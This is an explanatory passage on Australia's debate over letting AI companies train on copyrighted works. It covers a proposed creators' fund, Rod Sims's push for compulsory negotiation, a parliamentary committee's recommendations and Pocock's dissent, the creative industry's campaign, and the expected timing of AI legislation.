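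Defenders could answer that the fund is a cultural grant, like the payments Australian authors already receive for library lending, and is unrelated to copyright. This defence is stronger because Good Ancestors kept its proposed fund separate from the training permit, but a trade panel could still consider the fund's purpose. If ministers presented the fund to Australian artists as compensation for AI training, they would find it hard to argue to the US government that the two were unrelated.

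The Constitution's just terms rule also poses a difficulty, because it protects property taken from "any State or person", not just from Australians. Former competition regulator Rod Sims suggested that overseas rights holders might bring the constitutional challenge, Australasian Lawyer reported. They would have the strongest reason if a new law let companies copy their works but a fund paid only Australians.

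The coalition's economic warnings are less certain. It said Europe and the United States might block models trained in Australia as infringing copyright, which would reduce the value of training there. That depends on foreign courts treating a trained model as a copy of the works used to train it, and courts in London and Munich disagreed on this in November 2025. The coalition also forecast lost creative jobs and lower foreign investment in the creative sector, but gave no figures in its letter. It identified a gap in the investment argument, since a government that counts new data centres as a gain should also count film, music and publishing projects that might go elsewhere.

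### Rod Sims's alternative

Sims chaired the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission from 2011 to 2022. He led work on the News Media Bargaining Code, which Australasian Lawyer credits with making Google and Meta pay Australian media companies A$1 billion. On 13 November he told a conference of country newspapers that the government's proposals could make Australia a "tax haven" for AI companies. He also wrote the column in Dubbo Photo News that criticised robots.txt and OpenAI's warning about investment.

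He would prefer the government to urge or require AI companies to negotiate, directly or collectively, with the owners of material they clearly need. If that proved too difficult, he would leave the law unchanged and let voluntary deals and the courts settle the matter.

Sims argued that AI companies were seeking in Australia what they could not get in the United States. He wrote that copyright appears to have the same effect on AI in both countries, and cited more than 150 American court cases. Those cases show that American law is contested, but it still differs from Australian law, which has no general fair use defence.

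He also complained that AI companies seemed unwilling to deal with their suppliers, even though they would have far fewer than the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths. This is a fair point about newspapers and record labels, but not about the millions of copyright owners whose work is on the open web.

The bargaining code is only a partial precedent for AI. The government had leverage over Google and Meta because they wanted to keep serving Australian users, but an AI company can train its model in Oregon and still sell it to Australians. If the duty to negotiate applied only to training in Australia, the company could avoid it by training elsewhere. If it applied to any company selling AI services to Australians, the company would have to give up those sales to avoid it, but the law would have to cover copying done overseas. Sims does not say in his column which option he has in mind.

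His fallback would probably not affect data centres that only run finished models, because companies signed those leases under the existing law. It would put at risk only the training that might have followed a change in the law. It would also leave Australian creators unpaid for most training overseas, a problem that Scott Farquhar and the Productivity Commission both pointed out in 2025.

### "Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way"

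Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in late November, and Dynamic Business covered it on 24 November in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The report makes 46 recommendations, of which numbers 31 to 38 concern copyright, according to Piper Alderman. The recommendations do not change the law or bind the government.

The committee strongly recommended a mechanism that would make it easier and fairer for Australian creators and rights holders to be paid when companies train large language models on their work in Australia. It wanted strong penalties for companies that did not comply, including those that broke through technical protections. It said that creators must keep control of their work, and that reform should give AI companies the certainty they need to train in Australia.

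The committee therefore accepted the companies' main request, with conditions. It said AI companies "must pay for that Australian content first", and that a company training in Australia should have to negotiate a commercial deal with rights holders who are clearly identifiable and accessible. This is stricter than the deals option, which would let a developer stop negotiating once it had made the required number of agreements.

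But the report does not expressly recommend that companies get permission before training. A duty to negotiate also leaves open what happens if the two sides cannot agree. If the company may then use the work and pay a fee, the owner can no longer refuse. If it may not, any owner the company can find has a veto, much as they do now. The novelist in Hobart would probably count as identifiable, since the stories carry a name, but it is less clear whether the committee meant to include individuals with personal websites. The committee was concerned that small rights holders have little capacity to control the use of their work, and wanted the reform to meet their needs too.

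The penalties for breaking technical protections would suit an opt-out, because both September options relied on owners protecting their work digitally. They would also help under a permission rule, so they do not show that the committee preferred an opt-out. Its report seems compatible with either approach.

On transparency, the committee suggested that developers could "disclose, summarise or keep auditable records" of their training data. These options differ greatly in how much they would help someone enforce a right. With full disclosure, the novelist could search the data for the stories. A summary might show only that the data included a large number of personal websites, and an audit record would help only if the novelist could get an auditor or regulator to inspect it.

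These duties would apply only to companies that train in Australia. The conditions would give companies new reasons to train elsewhere, even as certainty removed one. Whether the exchange attracted any training would depend on the cost of the mechanism, whose design the committee left open.

The mechanism may also have the same treaty problem as the fund. Piper Alderman says the committee wanted payment for "Australian" creators and rights holders. If the law provided for that payment but let companies use foreign works for free, American and European publishers could make the national treatment argument against it.

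Pocock wrote a dissenting report opposing any opt-out and arguing that AI companies should have to seek permission. He also recommended leaving copyright law unchanged for three years while the government enforced the existing protections, which is close to the Productivity Commission's advice of December 2025.

| | Must the company ask first? | How would owners be paid? | Should the law change now? |
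|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Not expressly; it should negotiate with owners it can readily identify and reach | Commercial deals, and a new mechanism whose design is open | Yes |
| Pocock's dissent | Yes | By agreement, with existing rights enforced | No, not for three years |
| Sims | Yes | Direct and collective deals | Only to require negotiation; otherwise no |

APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomed the finding that creators must keep control of their work. As its title suggests, the music body would reconcile the committee's two aims through licensing. A company with a licence knows that the owner will not sue, so in APRA AMCOS's view existing law already offers certainty. Licensing works for a music catalogue, but the committee was also trying to cover creators too small to negotiate.

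The committee's proposals on investment mainly attached conditions to it. Recommendation 25 proposed licensing large data centres, with national standards for power, water and location. The committee wanted the centres to supply their own power and suggested that significant projects might reserve some computing capacity for public-interest uses. It also said that if companies trained their most advanced models in Australia, government agencies should get early access to them.

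Early access is a benefit Australia would not get from a data centre that only runs models. The committee had heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions could cut off access to foreign AI, even from close allies, so it had a security reason as well as an economic one to want models trained in Australia. But early access would not by itself stop Australia being cut off later.

The committee asked the government to consider ways of sharing the economic gains of AI companies and data centres across the community. The Australian Academy of Science complained that the committee recommended no concrete way to do this.

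### The campaign and the bill

Creative industry groups took their case to the public in November, when APRA AMCOS launched a campaign backed by the Australian Society of Authors, The Guardian and the record companies' association ARIA. The campaign, which The Point calls "Not theirs to take" and Rzeczpospolita calls "Not AI's to Take", asked supporters to sign a petition and write to their local members. In a video shown at the ARIA Awards, Elton John appealed for the protection of young Australian artists. Albanese has a local reason to pay attention, because 10% of workers in his Sydney electorate have creative or cultural jobs, compared with 4.2% nationally.

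The government has given more detail on the timing of its AI legislation than on its plans for copyright. Albanese promised in July to bring the Australian Standards for AI to Parliament early in 2027. UA.News, drawing on The Guardian, reported in late October that draft bills were expected by the end of 2026, with Parliament considering them in 2027. It described the copyright changes as part of a wider package on AI, data centres, energy and the economy, but did not say whether they would have their own bill.

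On 10 November the government announced another part of the package, under which the most advanced AI companies operating in Australia would have to report incidents promptly and let independent evaluators examine their models. A new safety regulator would enforce the rules. Piper Alderman's account of the announcement does not mention copyright. The government could therefore pass the safety and data centre standards first and leave copyright until later, although AI companies that wanted to train in Australia would then have new duties without any new permission to use copyrighted material.

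Responsibility for the package is still divided. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland handles copyright, and her office told IBTimes UK in October that it was still consulting. Andrew Charlton oversees the Office of AI, according to Head Topics.

In early December, Head Topics, summarising a Daily Mail opinion piece, still described the details of the final legislation as the real test of Albanese's July promise. Ministers had not publicly settled whether a company would have to ask before copying a particular book, or whether it would have to accept a refusal if the two sides could not agree on a price.
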